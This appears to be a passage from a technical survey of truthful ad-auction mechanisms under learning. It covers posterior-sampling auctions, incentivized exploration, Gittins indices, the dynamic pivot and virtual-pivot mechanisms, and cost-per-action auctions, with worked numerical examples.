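That doesn't follow. Someone who doesn't know when a run will end still has some idea of how likely it is to continue. If every round is followed by another with probability 0.99, a seller should weigh future profits as if the run were endless and its discount factor were 0.99. In the two-round advertising example, an advertiser who thinks the second round will take place with probability $q$ should bid $1 + q/36$, which is above its value for any $q > 0$. Risk aversion does little to justify the assumption either. A risk-averse seller prefers a sure profit to a gamble with the same average,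 but may still prefer a gamble with a higher average. Ghalme and colleagues concede that a risk-averse seller with beliefs about the future may deliberately lose a round, and leave such sellers to later work. The assumption is even harder to defend for search advertising, where everyone knows that another auction will follow.

For TSM-R, however, the assumption is largely unnecessary. The argument isn't in the paper, but it needs only the property of the draws that explained the two-round example. Given the draws in some round, no asking price earns seller $i$ more than honesty does, which is

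$$\max\left\{0,\; M\theta_i - \max_{j\ne i}(M\theta_j - b_j) - c_i\right\}.$$

This amount depends on the draws but not on the seller's true quality. For a seller who shares the platform's prior, the round 500 draws have the same joint distribution, as seen from round 1, as the round 1 draws, however the platform chooses sellers in between. A lie can therefore lose the seller money in the current round, but it can't change what the seller expects to earn in later rounds. So TSM-R is Bayesian incentive compatible over the whole run, provided that sellers are risk-neutral and rivals' asking prices don't react to what happens.

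An advertiser's situation is different because it earns money only from clicks, so its profit depends on the true CTR as well as on the draw. Learning makes the two correlated, and this correlation produces the 1/72.

TSM-R's guarantee for patient sellers also fails when they know more about their own quality than the platform does. Suppose a seller has a cost of 10, the platform's belief about its quality is uniform, $M = 50$, and the best rival offer is always worth 25 to the platform. With one round to follow, the seller can expect to earn 4.05 in that round after a satisfactory job, 0.45 after an unsatisfactory one, and 2.25 if the platform doesn't select it now. If the seller shares the platform's belief, the two outcomes are equally likely and average 2.25, so it has no reason to lie. But if it knows that its quality is only 0.2, being selected now lowers its expected earnings in the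 next round to 1.17, so it should ask for 11.08 instead of 10 to make immediate selection less likely.

### Is posterior sampling monotone in the bid?

The second-price rule can't give advertisers the same guarantee, but randomised rebates might. These rebates make any monotone allocation rule truthful over the whole run, so the platform would need to know whether a higher bid ever reduces an advertiser's expected number of clicks under posterior sampling.

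Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins proved that a class of rules they call well-formed is monotone on average over clicks. Such a rule is deterministic and picks an ad using only each ad's total clicks and impressions. Extra clicks never make an ad lose the slot, and a change in one ad's record never moves the slot between two other ads. UCB1 is well-formed, but posterior sampling isn't because it is not deterministic.

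With two advertisers, their proof also works for posterior sampling after a small change that isn't in the paper. The change is to fix the platform's random numbers for each round, as well as the stacks of cards that determine the clicks, so that an ad with the same record in the same round always gets the same draw. Whenever A has had as many impressions by a given round in the low-bid run as in the high-bid run, the same is true of B, so all the draws in that round are the same in both runs. The rest of the proof is the same as for UCB1, so a higher bid never brings A fewer clicks. Posterior sampling with rebates would be truthful on average over clicks and draws, although the rebates would be as extreme as with UCB1.

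This argument fails with three advertisers. Suppose B has a long record and its score is always close to 0.5, while C is untested and its score is uniform on $[0,1]$. If A's score is 0.4, A loses every round, half of them to B and half to C. If A raises its bid so that its score is 0.6, it loses only when C's score is above 0.6, so C wins every round that A loses. A's bid affects which rival the platform learns about in the rounds A doesn't win. Under UCB1 the rivals win those rounds in the same order whatever A bids, and the proof depends on this.

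The example doesn't show that a higher bid would reduce A's clicks on average. C wins less often than before, in 40% of the rounds instead of 50%. Nobody seems to have proved whether a higher bid can reduce an advertiser's average clicks when there are three or more advertisers. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins also leave the design of monotone rules open for many other bandit problems.

A platform might also want truthfulness for every click sequence, averaging only over its own draws. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins call the corresponding monotonicity condition weak. Posterior sampling violates it for some priors. Suppose the platform believes that an ad's CTR is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. There are two rounds, each with a uniform random price, and the user would click on the ad only in the second. With a bid of $b \le 1$, the ad wins the first round with probability $0.9b$,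 gets no click, and never appears again. It gets a click only if it loses the first round and wins the second, which has probability $0.9b(1 - 0.9b)$. Raising the bid from 0.5 to 1 cuts this from about 0.25 to 0.09. With a uniform prior, the same click sequence causes no problem, because one missing click affects the draws much less. Whether posterior sampling with that prior is monotone on every longer click sequence also has no published answer.

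The literature also uses "monotone" for other properties. In *Competing Bandits* (2020), posterior sampling with independent priors across options is "Bayesian-monotone", meaning that its expected reward never falls from one round to the next. This property does not involve bids. Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023), in *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, require a related monotonicity property in a market where workers decide how much effort to put into each job. They show that UCB and the simpler rule $\epsilon$-greedy have this property, but the workers submit no bids and receive no payments.

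### Users who misreport and users who need persuading

Posterior sampling can also fail when people misreport something other than a value. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (Hu and Duan, 2025) studies users who each arrive once and describe themselves to a system that then picks an option for them. In a clinical trial, for instance, a volunteer might invent an allergy to avoid a new treatment.

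Such users want the option that looks best for them now and don't benefit from exploration. Suppose one treatment looks best for two types of patient, but the system is surer of this for the first type. Posterior sampling might then give that treatment to 90% of the first type and 60% of the second, so a patient of the second type does better by claiming to be of the first type. Hu and Duan prove that posterior sampling isn't truthful in this setting. They also prove that its regret can grow in proportion to $T$, because misreports can keep the system from ever finding the best option for one type.

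In their repair, the system solves a linear program in each round to find the choice probabilities closest to those of posterior sampling. The solution must keep each option's overall probability unchanged, and no type may prefer another type's probabilities to its own. A solution always exists, because the system can give all types that would imitate one another the same averaged probabilities. The regret is $O(\ln T)$. The method involves no payments and assumes that users never return, so it can't control the incentives of an advertiser who bids again.

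A separate line of research has a name that invites confusion with truthful ad auctions. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, consider a website that recommends restaurants, films or routes. It would like some users to try little-known options, but it can't force them and doesn't pay them. Each user arrives once, sees only the recommendation, and knows the prior. The site is Bayesian incentive compatible in this sense if following the recommendation is always in the user's interest. For every recommended option $i$ and alternative $j$,

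$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i - \mu_j \mid \text{the site recommends } i] \ge 0,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average reward of option $i$.

The site achieves this by hiding its data. A user who gets an unusual recommendation can't tell whether the site is experimenting or has learned from earlier users that the option is good. If experiments are rare enough, the second possibility outweighs the first, and the user follows the recommendation. Mansour and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of options, such a site can learn at the best possible rate in $T$. They also show how to convert any bandit algorithm into one whose recommendations users will follow, while increasing expected regret over the prior by at most a constant factor that depends on the prior.

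Posterior sampling has the property almost by itself, as Sellke and Slivkins showed in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020). If the priors are independent and have the same mean, users will follow it from the first round. Otherwise it is enough to collect a certain number of samples of each option first, on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}, \qquad \varepsilon = \min_{i \neq j}\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu_i - \mu_j, 0)], \quad \delta = \min_i \Pr[i \text{ is best}].$$

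Like the two-round example, their proof relies on the fact that good results for an option raise both its expected reward and the chance that posterior sampling picks it. Collecting the initial samples can take many rounds, because the users who provide them must also be willing to follow those recommendations. The number of rounds typically grows exponentially with the strength of users' prior beliefs. When the options belong to businesses that want exposure, Sellke and Slivkins suggest charging the businesses an entry fee to pay for the samples.

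None of this makes an auction truthful. The users are one-time visitors who would rather leave exploration to others, whereas advertisers return and want their own ads explored. Users also have no private values to report, and they comply only because they can't see the data, while an advertiser sees at least its own clicks and charges. Sellke and Slivkins list auction design among the problems that differ substantially from theirs.

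Suppose a site uses posterior sampling to recommend one of two untested restaurants with the same uniform prior to each visitor. Every visitor does best to follow the recommendation. But suppose the restaurants bid for the recommendation in a Thompson sampling second-price auction with two rounds, and a click is worth 1 dollar to each. If one restaurant bids honestly, its score is uniform on $[0,1]$ in the first round and, averaged over test results, in the second as well, just like the random price in the earlier example. The other restaurant's best first bid is therefore again 37/36 dollars, which is more than a click is worth.

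## Charging advertisers for the learning they displace

Patient advertisers overbid in a second-price auction because an impression also brings them information, which neither the ranking nor the price takes into account. Economists found a remedy that assumes the platform has a correct prior for every ad's CTR, the advertisers share that prior, and everyone discounts the future at the same rate. The platform can then work out how much exploration maximises total welfare, and charge each winner for the value the other advertisers lose when it gets the impression. This makes honest bidding optimal for patient advertisers, but a new advertiser may have to pay more for a click than the click is worth to it.

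### What an untested ad is worth

Suppose the platform wants to maximise the expected value of all clicks, with a dollar in the next round worth $\delta$ dollars today. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that it can give each ad a number based only on that ad's own record and always show the ad with the highest number. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives the definition. For an ad whose clicks are worth $v$ each, the Gittins index is

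$$G = \max_{\tau \ge 1}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \delta^t\, v\,\hat\rho_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \delta^t\right]},$$

where $\hat\rho_t$ is the estimated CTR after $t$ more impressions and $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop, based on the clicks so far. The numerator is the discounted value of the impressions and the denominator is their discounted number, so the index is the best average value per impression that any stopping rule can achieve. This is the same number as the break-even charge per impression described earlier, for someone who may stop at any time.

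Stopping after one impression gives the current expected value, so the index can't be lower than that. It is higher if a bad result would be a reason to stop, because stopping after misses and continuing after clicks buys more impressions when the ad is good than when it is bad. This raises the average value per impression.

Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, published tables of the index. For a uniform prior, $\delta = 0.9$ and clicks worth 1, their figures give these values per impression:

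| Clicks so far | Misses so far | Estimated CTR | Gittins index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.635 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.537 |
| 99 | 99 | 0.500 | 0.504 |

An untested ad gets a premium of 0.203 over its estimated CTR, while an ad with 198 impressions gets 0.004. The premium shrinks as the discount factor $\delta$ falls. For the untested ad, the index is 0.621 with $\delta = 0.75$ and 0.559 with $\delta = 0.5$. Exploration bonuses approximate this premium and take less computation. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves that for normally distributed rewards the index approaches an upper confidence bound as $\delta$ approaches 1.

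Weber's proof that the index rule is optimal uses a gambler who runs the ads, keeps the value of the clicks and pays a charge for each impression. Each ad's charge starts at its index and falls whenever the index reaches a new low, so it is always just worthwhile to keep showing the ad. Under any policy, the clicks are worth no more on average than the charges paid. A gambler who always shows the ad with the highest index breaks even. That gambler also pays the largest charges first, which maximizes the discounted total because each ad's charge can only fall. No other policy can therefore produce clicks worth more.

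The proof requires that the platform show one ad at a time and that an ad's record change only when the ad is shown.

### The dynamic pivot mechanism

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) gives payments that make this allocation truthful. Let $W$ be the highest expected discounted welfare from the current round on, and let $W_{-i}$ be the same quantity for a market without advertiser $i$. The mechanism sets payments so that, in every round, $i$'s expected profit from then on equals its contribution to welfare, $W - W_{-i}$.

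With a single slot, the winner pays

$$p_i = (1-\delta)\,W_{-i}$$

and everyone else pays nothing. Showing $i$'s ad makes the others wait one round. Nothing about them changes in the meantime, so in the next round their prospects are again $W_{-i}$, which is worth $\delta W_{-i}$ today. The price is the difference.

Making rivals wait can cost them much less than the runner-up's value. In a scheduling example from Bergemann and Välimäki, each participant wants only one turn. If two rivals are waiting for turns worth 10 and 5 dollars and the discount factor is $\delta = 0.9$, the winner pays 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 5) = 1.45 dollars for delaying both by one round. A single second-price auction would charge 10 dollars, but here the runner-up still gets its turn one round later.

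To see why honesty is optimal, suppose $i$ will bid honestly from the next round on, and let $\hat v_i$ be its expected value for the current impression. If it wins now, it can expect

$$\hat v_i - (1-\delta)W_{-i} + \delta\left(\mathbb{E}[W'] - W_{-i}\right) = \hat v_i + \delta\,\mathbb{E}[W'] - W_{-i},$$

where $W'$ is welfare from the next round on. If it loses to $j$, the ad the platform would show if $i$ weren't there, it pays nothing and can expect $\delta(\mathbb{E}[W'] - \mathbb{E}[W'_{-i}])$. Since $W_{-i} = \hat v_j + \delta\,\mathbb{E}[W'_{-i}]$, this equals

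$$\hat v_j + \delta\,\mathbb{E}[W'] - W_{-i}.$$

In both cases, $i$'s profit is total welfare minus an amount that its bid can't change. The advertiser therefore wants the platform to choose whichever ad maximises welfare, and the platform does so if the bid is honest. Since no single dishonest bid raises the advertiser's profit, no plan of dishonest bids over several rounds does either.

The guarantee, which Bergemann and Välimäki call periodic ex post incentive compatibility, is stronger than Bayesian incentive compatibility because honesty is optimal whatever the rivals' current values and records are, as long as the rivals are honest. But honesty is optimal only on average over future clicks and over CTRs drawn from the prior, so the guarantee is weaker than truthfulness on average over clicks, which must hold for any CTRs.

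In exchange, the platform no longer needs to know which clicks it missed. In the earlier two-round auction, A's payment depended on whether a user would have clicked on B's ad. Here the platform charges for the clicks it expected B to get, which it can calculate from the prior. The $T^{2/3}$ lower bounds don't apply, because they concern auctions that are truthful for every click sequence.

### A newcomer against a known ad

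A numerical example, which isn't from any of these papers, shows what the mechanism charges. Advertiser A is established, and everyone knows that an impression is worth 60 cents to it. Advertiser B is new and values a click at 1 dollar, and the prior on its CTR is uniform. The discount factor is 0.9.

The platform shows B's ad because B's index is 0.703, even though an impression is worth 50 cents to B on average. Without B, A would get every round, so $W_{-B}$ is 0.6/0.1 = 6 dollars and B pays 0.1 × 6 = 60 cents per impression. This price depends only on A, so it stays the same while B keeps the slot.

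B can thus buy impressions at 60 cents each and stop whenever it likes. This is the stopping problem that defines the index. B wants to continue while its index is above 0.60, and the platform uses the same rule. If the first impression brings no click, B's index falls to 0.500 and A takes the slot for good. If it brings a click, the index rises to 0.800 and B stays. B also stays after one click and one miss, when its index is 0.635, even though it is again losing 10 cents per impression on average.

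B loses 10 cents on average on the first impression but expects a total profit of about 39 cents over the run. Total welfare rises by the same amount, from $6.00 to about $6.39.

If the platform charges per click, it has to divide the 60 cents by B's estimated CTR. B's first click costs $1.20, more than the click is worth. After one click, the estimate rises to 2/3 and the price falls to 90 cents.

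With two advertisers, as Bergemann and Välimäki point out, the winner pays the loser's current expected value, not the loser's index. If A wins after B's first miss, it pays 33 cents, although B's index is 0.500. The index is higher because it includes the value of the option to drop B. That option is worth nothing without A, because the platform would have no other ad to switch to.

This changes if a third advertiser, C, joins and is known to value an impression at 90 cents. C wins every round and pays about 64 cents, which is more than either rival's expected value because, without C, the platform would test B and could fall back on A.

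Exploration raises welfare by 39 cents but lowers the platform's revenue. If the platform never explored and both advertisers bid honestly, A would win every round at 50 cents, for a discounted revenue of 5.00 dollars. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, revenue is about 4.61 dollars, while A and B each gain about 39 cents. The platform earns 60 cents instead of 50 while B has the slot, but if B does badly, the platform has to sell to A for much less. Bergemann and Välimäki guarantee only that no payment is ever negative.

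### Who pays for the test

The platform pays for learning when exploration phases are free, and it also loses revenue under posterior sampling when an untested ad wins because of a high random draw. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, a new advertiser pays for its own test. This gives the advertiser the right incentive because it also keeps the gains if the test goes well, but it needs enough money to pay for the test and the patience to wait for those gains.

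Bergemann and Välimäki require that an advertiser never expects to do better by leaving for good. This condition holds for B at every point, but B can still lose money in a round or over the whole run. If B gets a click and then two misses, its index falls to 0.516 and it loses the slot. By then B has paid 1.20 dollars for a click worth 1 dollar, or 1.80 dollars if the platform charges by the impression.

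Honest bidding also depends on B being as patient as the platform assumes. With a discount factor of 0.75, B's index would be 0.621, so it would still accept the test. With 0.5, the index would be 0.559, so B would bid low to avoid being shown at 60 cents. A short-sighted B would also refuse the test, so the mechanism isn't per-round truthful. A small business with a tight budget may refuse too, even if it cares about the future.

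If the platform tried to help B by charging 50 cents now and recovering the other 10 later, an advertiser who wanted only one impression, worth 55 cents to it, would take the slot and never come back, even though the impression was worth 60 cents to A. Bergemann and Välimäki use this kind of argument to prove that their payments are unique. If advertisers can have such short-lived interests, no other efficient mechanism offers the same guarantees while neither charging nor paying anyone who can no longer affect the allocation.

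### Returning the money to the advertisers

The simplest way to make advertisers care about total welfare is to pay each of them whatever the others gain, but that would be very expensive. The dynamic pivot mechanism avoids this expense by also charging each advertiser $W_{-i}$, which leaves the platform with a surplus. The mechanism in Athey and Segal's *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013) balances the budget exactly, so all payments go from one participant to another.

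A single round illustrates the principle. An impression is worth a known 60 cents to A and either 80 or 20 cents to B, with equal probability. Only B knows which. If B reports 80, it gets the slot and A gets nothing, and if B reports 20, A gets the slot and its 60 cents of value. Before the report, A therefore expects 30 cents. B pays A if its report lowers this expectation and is paid by A if its report raises it, in each case by the amount of the change. B therefore pays 30 cents if it reports 80 and receives 30 cents if it reports 20. The difference is 60 cents, which is the value A loses when B wins, so B has the same incentive as under the pivot mechanism. If B is honest, the payments average out to zero.

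In a repeated market, every report of new private information triggers such a payment, calculated from the change in the others' expected discounted value. The others fund the payment, but lying can't reduce the amount they expect to pay. If the reporter is honest, the report changes that expected value by zero on average, whatever happened before.

The result is efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible if the participants' private information is independent. Bergemann and Välimäki note that securing participation in Athey and Segal's mechanism also requires patient participants and private information whose distribution settles down in the long run, whereas the pivot mechanism needs neither condition. Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, argues that Athey and Segal's solution isn't robust, especially with three or more participants.

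An ad platform has little use for a mechanism that earns it nothing. Such a mechanism would make more sense for a group of firms, or departments of one company, that share advertising space and want to use it well.

### Exploring for revenue

Kakade, Lobel and Nazerzadeh (2013), in *Optimal Dynamic Mechanism Design and the Virtual-Pivot Mechanism*, design the mechanism for a platform that wants to maximise profit. They build on Myerson's result for a single sale, in which the seller replaces each bidder's value with a lower virtual value,

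$$\phi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)},$$

where $F$ is the distribution of values and $f$ its density. The deduction reflects the profit that a seller has to leave to bidders with higher values so that they don't pretend to have this one. If values are uniform on $[0,1]$, the virtual value is $2v - 1$.

In Kakade and colleagues' main advertising example, an advertiser knows its profit per sale from the start but learns only over time how many impressions lead to sales. They show that the platform has to leave advertisers a profit only for what those advertisers know at the start, and can charge in advance for the expected benefit of anything they learn later. The virtual-pivot mechanism therefore adjusts values once, for the initial information, and then explores much as the dynamic pivot mechanism would.

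In the example with A and B, suppose that B's value per click, $v$, is private and uniform on $[0,1]$, and that A's 60 cents is public, so the platform can charge A the full amount. To maximise welfare, the platform should test B if $0.703v$ exceeds 0.60, which requires a value above about 85 cents. To maximise revenue, it should test B only if $0.703(2v-1)$ exceeds 0.60, which requires a value above about 93 cents. If B values a click at 90 cents, the platform would therefore test it to maximise welfare but not to maximise revenue.

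Kakade and colleagues show that when there is a single buyer, the platform can offer a menu of contracts, each with an upfront fee and a fixed price for every later impression. In the example, if B values a click at 1 dollar, it would choose the highest fee and pay 60 cents per impression. If it values a click at 95 cents, it would choose a lower fee and pay about 63 cents per impression. With several buyers, an advertiser that pays more upfront gets more weight in the allocation. In both cases, a newcomer has to pay for access before it knows how good its ad is.

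The mechanism has the same periodic incentive and participation guarantees as the dynamic pivot mechanism. It requires an advertiser's value to be the product or sum of two parts, one based on the advertiser's initial information and the other on what it learns later. The initial information must also be independent of the later signals. Kakade and colleagues give examples in which their method fails without such a structure.

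### When beliefs differ

All these mechanisms depend on correct shared priors, while the auctions that Babaioff and colleagues designed work without any prior. The assumption of correct shared priors matters most when an advertiser knows something about a rival, as another example, not taken from the papers, shows.

Suppose an impression is known to be worth 78 cents to B. A's ad is untested, and the shared belief is that an impression is worth 80 or 40 cents to A, with equal probability. One impression would reveal which. With $\delta = 0.9$, A's index is about 76.4 cents, which is below B's 78, so B wins every round, pays A's average value of 60 cents and makes a discounted profit of 1.80 dollars.

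B could bid low for one round to let the platform test A. If A is worth 40 cents, B wins from then on at that price and earns 3.42 dollars. If A is worth 80 cents, B gets nothing. The average is 1.71 dollars, so B does better to bid honestly if it shares the platform's belief. This result depends on the shared belief, because if B knows that A's ad is worth only 40 cents, it gains 1.62 dollars by losing on purpose.

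An advertiser that knows more about its own ad is easier to accommodate. In Bergemann and Välimäki's model, bidders report their beliefs about their own values, and the winner's price doesn't depend on its report. This works if the platform charges per impression. If the platform instead used the reported click-through rate to convert that price into a price per click, every advertiser would report a high rate to make its clicks cheaper.

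A large platform can probably estimate a good prior for new ads from the many thousands it has already shown. This prior helps with the average newcomer, but not with an advertiser who has seen a particular rival's ad fail on another site.

### Computing the allocation and the price

Nazerzadeh and colleagues object that these mechanisms require an exact solution of the platform's optimisation problem. For the allocation, this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the index can be approximated closely. Katehakis and Derman calculate it by solving a problem in which, after each impression, the platform can continue with an ad or reset it to its starting record. They restrict the calculation to a finite set of records, which gives upper and lower limits for the index, and enlarge the set until the limits are close. The index is proportional to the value of a click, so one table works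 for every ad with the same type of prior. The platform multiplies the bid by the table entry for the ad's record, as it would by a CTR estimate in an ordinary auction.

The tables are much larger when each round is a single page view. An advertiser who looks a month ahead on a search term with 10,000 auctions a day has a discount factor of about 0.999997, and the table has to cover records of hundreds of thousands of impressions.

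The price is harder to compute than the ranking. With two or more rivals, $W_{-i}$ depends on all their records together, so it can't be looked up in a table. The platform could instead estimate it by simulating the market without advertiser $i$, drawing CTRs from its current beliefs and running the index rule on simulated clicks. The discounted value of those clicks is an unbiased estimate of $W_{-i}$, and $i$'s bid can't influence it.

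Approximate indices also weaken the incentive to be truthful only to a limited extent. Katehakis and Derman report that if the computed indices are close to the exact ones, the expected value of the clicks is close to the maximum. This implies a bound on the gain from lying, although none of these papers states it. In the general form of the mechanism, $i$ pays $W_{-i}$, minus what the others get in this round, minus $\delta$ times the next round's $W_{-i}$. Over the whole run, these payments add up to the initial $W_{-i}$ minus the others' total value. The advertiser's profit is then total welfare minus a constant under any allocation rule, so if the rule always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, no advertiser can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying. But $\varepsilon$ is measured against everyone's welfare, so it can be large relative to one advertiser's profit. In the example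 with A and B, an error of 1% of welfare is about 6 cents, or a sixth of B's expected profit.

The index rule is no longer exactly optimal if the run ends at a known date and there is no discounting. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) proves that a version adapted to this case still has near-optimal regret for normally distributed rewards. The adapted version also did better than UCB and posterior sampling in experiments.

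### Drifting click-through rates and unknown markets

The index rule fails if CTRs change while the platform isn't showing the ads, for example because a seasonal offer becomes less attractive. The dynamic pivot mechanism still applies, because Bergemann and Välimäki's general model lets each participant's situation change randomly in every round, whoever has the slot. But everyone has to know the probabilities of each change, the platform has to solve the full planning problem for all ads together, and the price is no longer simply $(1-\delta)W_{-i}$.

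Nazerzadeh and colleagues' mechanism needs no prior, but it is truthful only asymptotically. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, instead let the platform learn VCG payments while it runs auctions in a changing market. They write that earlier work on learning such mechanisms covered bandit problems and markets that restart after every episode. Their market never restarts. It moves between a finite number of states, and both the current state and the platform's allocation affect the next state. At the start, the platform knows neither the transition probabilities nor the bidders' values.

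To calculate advertiser $i$'s VCG payment, the platform needs to know how well the other advertisers would do under the policy it would choose without $i$, but it never runs that policy. Leon and Etesami solve this by having the platform choose among allocations at random, so that it explores every state and allocation enough to evaluate policies it doesn't use. They divide the run into episodes of increasing length and update the policy and prices only between episodes. Each episode begins with a waiting period while the market adjusts to the new policy, because data from the transition would be misleading.

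With high probability, the average regret per round provably falls to an arbitrarily small level for welfare, the seller's utility and the bidders' utility. In the limit, the mechanism is approximately efficient, truthful and individually rational.

These guarantees are weaker than those for auctions with fixed CTRs. An arbitrarily small regret per round can still add up to total regret proportional to $T$, whereas the randomised rebates keep the total to about $\sqrt T$. Leon and Etesami also assume that the market can move from any state to any other in a single round, with a probability above some fixed minimum. This may suit demand that fluctuates from hour to hour, but it rules out an ad that wears out permanently.

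The advertisers in the model care only about their average profit over infinitely many rounds. A lie that raises profit for only the first million rounds doesn't change that average, so the guarantee of truthfulness doesn't rule it out.

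## Advertisers who learn their own value and report the outcomes

So far, advertisers have known what a click is worth to them, and the platform has counted the clicks itself. Neither is true if advertisers pay per sale or per another action, such as a completed form. An advertiser then learns what an impression is worth only by winning it and waiting to see whether a sale follows, and the platform knows only what the advertiser reports. The advertiser can therefore misreport the outcome of each impression it wins.

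Nazerzadeh and colleagues say advertisers might still prefer this scheme because they don't have to estimate the value of a click in advance for thousands of search terms, and because a fake sale usually costs more to produce than a fake click. The platform could require tracking software on the advertiser's website, but even a moderately sophisticated advertiser could tamper with the software if that paid enough.

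### Free samples and a running bill

It is hard to find a price that works here. If the platform charges the second-highest estimated value for every impression, it will sometimes overcharge an advertiser whose own estimate was too high. If it waives the charge whenever the advertiser reports no sale, the advertiser will report no sale. The mechanism by Nazerzadeh and colleagues separates the charge for an impression from the report on that impression. In round $t$ the platform proceeds as follows:

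1. With probability $\eta(t)$ it explores, giving the impression to a random advertiser for free.
2. Otherwise it exploits, giving the impression to the advertiser with the highest estimated value per impression. Nobody has to bid.
3. The winner reports what the impression brought in, and the platform updates its estimate.
4. If it was an exploitation round, the winner also pays the balance of a running bill.

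The bill covers the advertiser's earlier wins in exploitation rounds, but not the current one. After round $t$, advertiser $i$ has paid a total of

$$\sum_{k<t} y_{i,k}\,\min\{\hat\gamma_k(t),\; \hat\mu_{i,k}(k)\},$$

where $y_{i,k}$ is 1 if $i$ won exploitation round $k$ and 0 otherwise. The first number in the brackets is the best rival's value in round $k$, as the platform estimates it now. The second is $i$'s own estimated value at the time of the win.

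Suppose average values don't change, and A wins with an estimate of 50 cents while its only rival, B, has an estimate of 40 cents. A pays nothing yet. When A wins again, with its estimate at 55 cents, it pays 40 cents for the first impression. B then gets a free impression that leads to no sale, and its estimate drops to 30 cents. At A's third win, the bill for its first two impressions is 60 cents, at 30 cents each. A has already paid 40 cents, so it pays 20 more. The platform has in effect refunded the 10 cents it overcharged for the first impression. If B's estimate had instead risen to 52 cents, the bill would have been 50 + 52 = 102 cents, because A never owes more for an impression than its own estimate when it won.

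A can do little to lower this bill, which depends mainly on what B reports. If A hides sales, its own estimate falls and it loses impressions it would have liked to buy, while inventing sales makes it win impressions that cost more than they are worth. A's incentives are the same as in a second-price auction, except that A may gain from errors in the estimates.

If average values don't change, an honest advertiser also never pays more in total than its impressions have brought in. It pays only when it wins an exploitation round, and its average report is then at least as high as the rival estimate that sets the price of its past impressions.

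Shen, Wang and Zuo (2018), in *Ex-post IR Dynamic Auctions with Cost-per-action Payments*, prove that no non-trivial auction of this type can combine exact truthfulness with a guarantee that honest advertisers never lose money. With a single round, this is because the platform can't charge an advertiser that reports no sale, so if it charged for a reported sale, the advertiser would hide it. Shen and colleagues also show how to obtain the guarantee without exact truthfulness, using what they call credit accounts.

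### What condition C1 requires

Let $\mu_{i,t}$ be the expected value of an impression to advertiser $i$ in round $t$, and let $\Delta_t$ be the largest error in the platform's estimates in that round if everyone has been honest. Nazerzadeh and colleagues call their central condition C1:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{t\le T}\mu_{i,t} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\right] = o\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta(t)\,\mu_{i,t}\right]\right).$$

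The notation $o(\cdot)$ means that the left side becomes negligible relative to the right side as $T$ grows. The left side is an upper bound, up to a constant factor, on what an advertiser can gain by lying. The right side is proportional to the value of the free impressions, which are split equally among the $n$ advertisers.

The proof bounds what a liar can gain in each exploitation round. In a round it would have won anyway, the liar can't push its expected price more than about $2\Delta_t$ below the true second-highest value. In a round it wins only because it lied, its expected profit is at most about $4\Delta_t$. It also never pays for its last win, which accounts for the maximum in the formula. An honest advertiser makes at least about $1/n$ of the right side from free impressions alone.

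To define asymptotic Bayesian incentive compatibility, suppose every advertiser except $i$ is honest. Let $U_i(T)$ be $i$'s expected total profit over the first $T$ rounds if it is honest too, and let $\tilde U_i(T)$ be the most it could expect from any other strategy. The mechanism meets the definition if

$$\tilde U_i(T) - U_i(T) = o\big(U_i(T)\big).$$

The definition requires only that the gain from lying become a negligible share of honest profit as $T$ grows, so the gain in dollars can grow without limit if honest profit grows faster. A platform can therefore satisfy the definition by giving away more impressions, which raises honest profit without removing the opportunity to lie. The definition also gives no bound for any particular $T$, so an advertiser planning a campaign of 100,000 impressions can't tell from it whether lying would add 1% or 50% to its profit.

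### How much exploration C1 demands

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper in this form, shows which exploration rates satisfy C1 when each advertiser's values are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The calculation uses $\eta(t) = t^{-a}$ and omits constants and logarithms.

By round $t$, a losing ad has had about $t^{1-a}$ free impressions, so its estimate is off by about $t^{-(1-a)/2}$. Over $T$ rounds these errors add up to about $T^{(1+a)/2}$. The free impressions add up to about $T^{1-a}$. C1 therefore requires

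$$\frac{1+a}{2} < 1 - a, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a < \frac13.$$

At $a = 1/3$ both sides are of order $T^{2/3}$, so the platform has to give away more than $T^{2/3}$ impressions. That is slightly worse than the $T^{2/3}$ regret of auctions with separate phases, which are truthful for every click sequence.

| Exploration rate | Free impressions in a million rounds | Effect of a run ten times as long on the bound for the relative gain from lying |
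| --- | --- | --- |
| $t^{-0.1}$ | 28% | falls by 55% |
| $t^{-0.2}$ | 7.9% | falls by 37% |
| $t^{-0.3}$ | 2.3% | falls by 11% |
| $t^{-0.4}$ | 0.7% | rises by 26% |

A rate just inside the limit sacrifices little but takes effect extremely slowly. With $t^{-0.3}$, the bound on the relative gain falls as $T^{-0.05}$, so halving it requires a run about a million times as long.

Nazerzadeh and colleagues work through the same case with the rate

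$$\eta_\varepsilon(t) = \min\{1,\; n\,t^{-\varepsilon}\ln^{1+\varepsilon} t\},$$

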